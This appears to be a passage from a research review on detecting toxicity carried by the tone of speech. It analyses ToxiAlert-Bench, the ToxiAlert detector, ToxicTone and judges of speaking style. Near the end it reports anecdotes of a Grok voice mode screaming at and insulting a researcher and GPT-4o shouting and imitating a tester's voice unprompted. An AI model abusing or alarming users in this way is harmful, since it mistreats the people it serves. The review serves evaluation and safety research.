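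| Category | Voice-only clips | Synthetic toxic clips | Real toxic clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 2,355 | 2,143 | 681 |
| Horror | 2,448 | 2,366 | 501 |
| Sexual | 1,925 | 1,899 | 1,127 |
| Four other categories | 0 | 0 | 7,515 |

The team designed all 6,408 synthetic toxic clips to be toxic only in the voice. If they all kept that label after human checks, 95% of the voice-only clips are synthetic and the other 320 are real. Even if every real clip in the first three categories were toxic only in the voice, 66% of the voice-only clips would still be synthetic.

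If 320 of the voice-only clips are real, they would make up about 3% of the toxic real recordings. Transcript scoring could then catch at most 97% of those recordings, not 59%. But 97% is also a poor estimate for ordinary speech. The team found toxic recordings by having two audio models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and R1-AQA, screen 296,717 clips from existing speech collections. Similar models did badly at noticing toxic voices in the team's own tests, so the screening probably missed many.

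### The detector and its scores

The team's detector, ToxiAlert, uses wav2vec 2.0 to convert the sound into a sequence of vectors. Two small networks, called heads, make predictions from these vectors. The source head gives two separate probabilities, one that the words are toxic and one that the voice is, so it can report either, both or neither. The category head labels the sound as safe or as one of seven kinds of toxicity.

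Training has three stages. The source head learns first, on sarcastic, horror and sexual clips plus some safe ones, because only these three categories include every combination of toxic words and voice. The category head learns next, on all seven categories. Finally, both learn together by minimising

total loss = 0.2 × source loss + 0.8 × category loss

where a loss measures how wrong a head's predictions are. When the team removed the source head, the accuracy of the categories fell from 80.0% to 75.0%, so learning where the toxicity is seems to help with identifying its kind.

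The table shows F1 scores, in percent, for identifying each source of toxicity.

| System | Toxic voice | Toxic words |
|---|---|---|
| ToxiAlert | 83.3 | 75.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.6 | 42.7 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 3.8 | 34.8 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 0.3 | 27.3 |

GPT-4o Audio almost never correctly identified the voice as a source of toxicity. Its accuracy on this question was 71.5%, the same as a system would have scored by always answering "not the voice".

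Among clips that were toxic only in the voice, ToxiAlert correctly classified 91.6% of the sarcastic ones, 97.6% of the horror ones and 98.1% of the sexual ones.

### What the detector may have learned

The comparison favours ToxiAlert because it was trained on nearly 23,000 clips from the same dataset, while Gemini and GPT-4o were only given a prompt. Ba and colleagues also trained the older DeToxy classifier on their clips. It scored 85.7% at telling toxic clips from safe ones, compared with 86.3% for ToxiAlert and 75.4% for Gemini. Much of ToxiAlert's lead over the general models on that task probably comes from the training data rather than the two-headed design.

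For the synthetic clips, GPT-4o wrote emotionally charged sentences without explicit language, on themes such as psychological horror or subtle sexual tension. DubbingX, a commercial synthesiser, then read each sentence in the voice of a character that the team expected to sound sarcastic, frightening or sexual. ToxiAlert can't have succeeded just by telling synthetic from human speech, because half of the synthetic clips are safe. But it may have learned to recognise the characters the team used for each category.

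It may also have learned from the words. A harmless sentence full of dread can still be easy to recognise as horror, so a text classifier trained on these transcripts might find many of the "voice-only" clips. In that case the 59% limit would be too low. Ivry and Watanabe's unsafe dialogues have a similar problem because the words and the emotion changed together. A better test would use the same sentence in both a harmless voice and a toxic one.

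The published scores suggest that the voice-only clips were unusually easy. If the test set has the same mix of sources as the whole dataset, ToxiAlert's accuracy on the remaining clips in each category follows from the other figures:

| Category | Accuracy, voice-only clips | Accuracy, all clips | Implied accuracy, other clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 91.6% | 81.1% | about 29% |
| Horror | 97.6% | 90.9% | about 52% |
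| Sexual | 98.1% | 81.9% | about 53% |

The other clips have toxic words, and most or all of them are real recordings. The drop could therefore mean that ToxiAlert is worse at recognising toxic words than toxic voices, or that it is worse on real speech than on speech from DubbingX. If the 320 estimate is right, the test set should contain about 64 real voice-only clips, and reporting the accuracy on those alone would help to separate the two explanations.

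Ba and colleagues tested a toxic-or-safe version of ToxiAlert on recordings from DeToxy's dataset. It found 80.9% of the toxic clips, and GPT-4o Audio found 48.5%. ToxiAlert's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on toxic and on safe clips, was 72.3%, so it must have flagged about 36% of the safe clips. With the same error rates, it would flag about 37% of a spoken language model's answers if 2% were toxic. Ba and colleagues say the dataset's labels cover only toxicity in the words, so this test can't show whether ToxiAlert recognises a toxic voice outside its own dataset.

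### Can tone alone be toxic?

Ba and colleagues write that toxic speech often includes hostile intent, but their horror category doesn't fit this well. Someone can use a frightening voice to tell a ghost story to a listener who wants to hear one. Sarcasm can be teasing between friends, and sexual speech can be welcome. The clips last less than seven seconds on average, often too short to show how the speakers know each other. Some of the dataset's labels for toxic words are just as broad, including "Death" and "Political Sensitivity".

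A narrower definition would count a voice as toxic only if it turned harmless words into an insult, a threat or sexual harassment aimed at someone. A contemptuous "well done" would count, but a spooky bedtime story would not. This definition is closer to how Perspective and MuTox define toxic language, and it would avoid penalising a spoken language model for performing a horror scene that the user asked for.

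The definition has a large effect on the limit for transcript scoring:

| Categories counted as toxic | Toxic clips | Toxic only in the voice | Maximum recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 16,232 | 41% | 59% |
| All except horror | 13,365 | 32% | 68% |
| All except horror and sarcasm | 10,541 | 18% | 82% |

Excluding all sarcasm goes too far, because some of it is plainly meant to humiliate. But the dataset doesn't label whether a sarcastic clip is aimed at anyone, so nobody can calculate the limit for the narrower definition.

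The maker of a voice product for children might prefer a broad definition of toxicity, so as to block frightening or sexual voices whether or not they are hostile. But that is a decision about what content suits the audience, and calling all such content toxic makes results harder to compare. Intent is also a poor test for generated speech, because it is unclear whether a model has any. The effect on a reasonable listener would be an easier test to apply.

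Roblox's researchers hold that detecting toxic speech is a matter of representing its meaning. This view is compatible with vocal toxicity if "meaning" includes what the tone conveys. A sarcastic compliment is insulting because of what it means, but the listener needs the tone to understand that meaning.

Threats are the clearest case under the narrower definition, but ToxiAlert-Bench has no voice-only threats. Ba and colleagues decided that only sarcasm, horror and sexual content consistently appeared in the voice alone. The dataset probably also contains few wordless sexual sounds, because the synthetic clips all started as written sentences and as few as 26 of the voice-only sexual clips may be real. The paper still uses moaning to explain why text moderation isn't enough.

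### Toxic tone in real Mandarin speech

ToxicTone, the Mandarin dataset by Luo and colleagues, does include threatening voices, and it uses recordings of real people. Annotators marked specific words as a source of toxicity nearly 8,000 times but a threatening tone only about 560 times.

Luo and colleagues found that adding an emotion encoder, a network trained to represent the emotion in speech, raised a transcript-based classifier's F1 from 57.5 to 62.5. Recall rose from 59.1% to 70.1% while precision stayed at about 56%, so the classifier found more toxic clips without a larger share of false flags. This is better evidence for the value of tone than ToxiAlert's scores, because the voices are real and the transcripts were the same with and without the encoder. But the encoder may also have picked up some of the words.

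The team then trained a separate classifier for each source of toxicity. For toxicity from specific words, F1 was about 0.73 to 0.75 whichever encoder they used. For angry and sarcastic tones, the best system combined transcripts, emotion and general acoustic features. For threatening tones, transcripts alone worked best, perhaps because there were too few examples to learn what a threat sounds like, or because the words were often threatening too.

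ToxicTone has nearly the opposite weakness to ToxiAlert-Bench. Its voices are real, but its text filter removed most clips with harmless words. Neither dataset provides many recordings of real people saying harmless words in a hostile way.

### How researchers judge the tone of spoken answers

Research on the tone of generated speech mostly examines whether the tone suits the conversation. Yang and colleagues' benchmark, ParaS2SBench, gives a spoken language model the same sentence spoken in two contrasting styles, such as happy and angry, and scores whether each answer fits. Because the words are identical, a model can't do well on both versions by responding to the words alone.

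Their automatic judge works in stages:

1. Whisper transcribes the user's sentence and the model's answer.
2. Specialised audio models describe the user's emotion, sarcasm, age and gender, and the tone of the answer.
3. A text model compares these descriptions with the transcripts and gives a score from 1 to 5.

Yang and colleagues trained the models that describe the user on sentences spoken in several styles, so that the words gave no clue to the right label. They then compared several versions of the judge with human scores:

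| Judge | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| A GPT audio model, listening directly | 0.618 |
| Staged judge, with the user's true style but no information about the answer's tone | 0.757 |
| The same, with a description of the answer's tone | 0.776 |
| Staged judge that also had to infer the user's style | 0.723 |

Yang and colleagues found that the audio model often guessed the tone from the words. In a toxicity test, such a judge could mistake a contemptuous compliment for a friendly one. Their staged judge agreed with people almost as well when it had no information about the answer's tone, so most of its agreement came from the words of the answer and the user's known style. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that it can judge how an answer sounds.

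Their benchmark also compared spoken language models with a cascade of Whisper, a GPT text model and a synthesiser. The cascade scored 3.18 out of 5, GPT-4o's audio model 3.40 and Gemini 3.55, while a system that received the user's true style scored 4.73. The spoken language models were only slightly better than a system that can't detect tone. However, the scores measure how well a reply fits, not whether it is toxic, and a cheerful reply to bad news can fit poorly without being abusive.

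Audio models are better judges when they are told which style to listen for. In *Audio-Aware Large Language Models as Judges for Speaking Styles*, Chiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked spoken language models to read sentences in a specified style. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings correlated with each person's ratings at 0.64 on average, compared with 0.60 between pairs of people. GPT-4o's correlation was only 0.36, which fits Yang and colleagues' poor result with a GPT judge.

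People agreed much less about style in role-played conversations, where the correlation between pairs was 0.253. Averaging several listeners reduces this noise. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result in psychological testing, gives the reliability of the average of k raters whose ratings have a typical correlation of ρ:

reliability = k·ρ / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ)

If the correlation between listeners' ratings is 0.253, reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take about 12 listeners per conversation, compared with three if it is 0.60. Two experts labelled every ToxiAlert-Bench clip, with a kappa of 0.82. They may have agreed so well partly because the synthetic characters exaggerated their tone, so agreement is likely to be lower on ordinary spoken answers.

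Other tests measure parts of a speaking style. *Style Amnesia* (2025) uses one program to classify emotion and others to measure volume and speed. *AudioJudge* (2025) asks an audio model to compare two answers and instructs it not to reward an answer whose words express excitement but whose voice sounds flat. *WavBench* (2026) tests whether models can produce a requested emotion, accent or other vocal feature, and reports an average accuracy of 79% for GPT-4o Audio, the best model tested, so at least some models can change their voice considerably on request.

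### Toxic tone that nobody asked for

No one seems to have published a measurement of how often spoken language models use a toxic tone unprompted.

In *Speak Your Mind*, Bokkahalli Satish, Lameris and colleagues (2025) had models continue recordings of breathy, creaky and ordinary voices, without asking for any particular style, and then measured the voice in each continuation. The models included the Expressive version of Spirit LM, which Nguyen and colleagues had not tested for toxicity. The continuations drifted toward an ordinary voice, especially for female speakers. The experiment shows that researchers can measure unprompted changes in a model's voice, although a creaky voice does not indicate hostility.

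Aloufi and colleagues looked for patronising and belittling language in written answers. Both models answered harmless questions in a neutral tone. When requests were unsafe, Phi-4 tended to be dismissive and Qwen2-Audio tended to moralise. If a spoken language model behaves similarly, its refusals would be a good place to look for a contemptuous tone of voice.

Automatic judges may miss subtle differences in how models treat people. In *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) tested three speech models on six English accents. The answers stayed polite but were less helpful to speakers with an Eastern European accent. Human raters were significantly more sensitive to the differences than language models used as judges.

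The other evidence is anecdotal. The Decoder, a news site, reported that Grok's "Unhinged" voice mode, which xAI designed to be abusive, let out a 30-second scream after a researcher repeatedly interrupted it, then insulted him and ended the conversation. In one of OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o, the model shouted "No!" unprompted and continued in a voice like the tester's. This could well alarm a listener, but OpenAI treated it as a voice imitation problem. According to ConductAtlas's summary of the system card, OpenAI also acknowledged that its restrictions on erotic and violent speech don't cover wordless sounds such as moans.

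Measuring toxicity in the voice directly looks feasible. Liu and Mitra (2026) point out in *Voice or Stereotype?* that most speech-to-speech models answer in a single fixed voice. An evaluator could ask the model to reread each of its answers in a neutral tone, much as *Style Amnesia* does to measure volume, compare the two recordings acoustically, and have people listen to the pairs that differ most. They would also need to check a random sample of the remaining pairs, in case the comparison missed a quiet, contemptuous voice.
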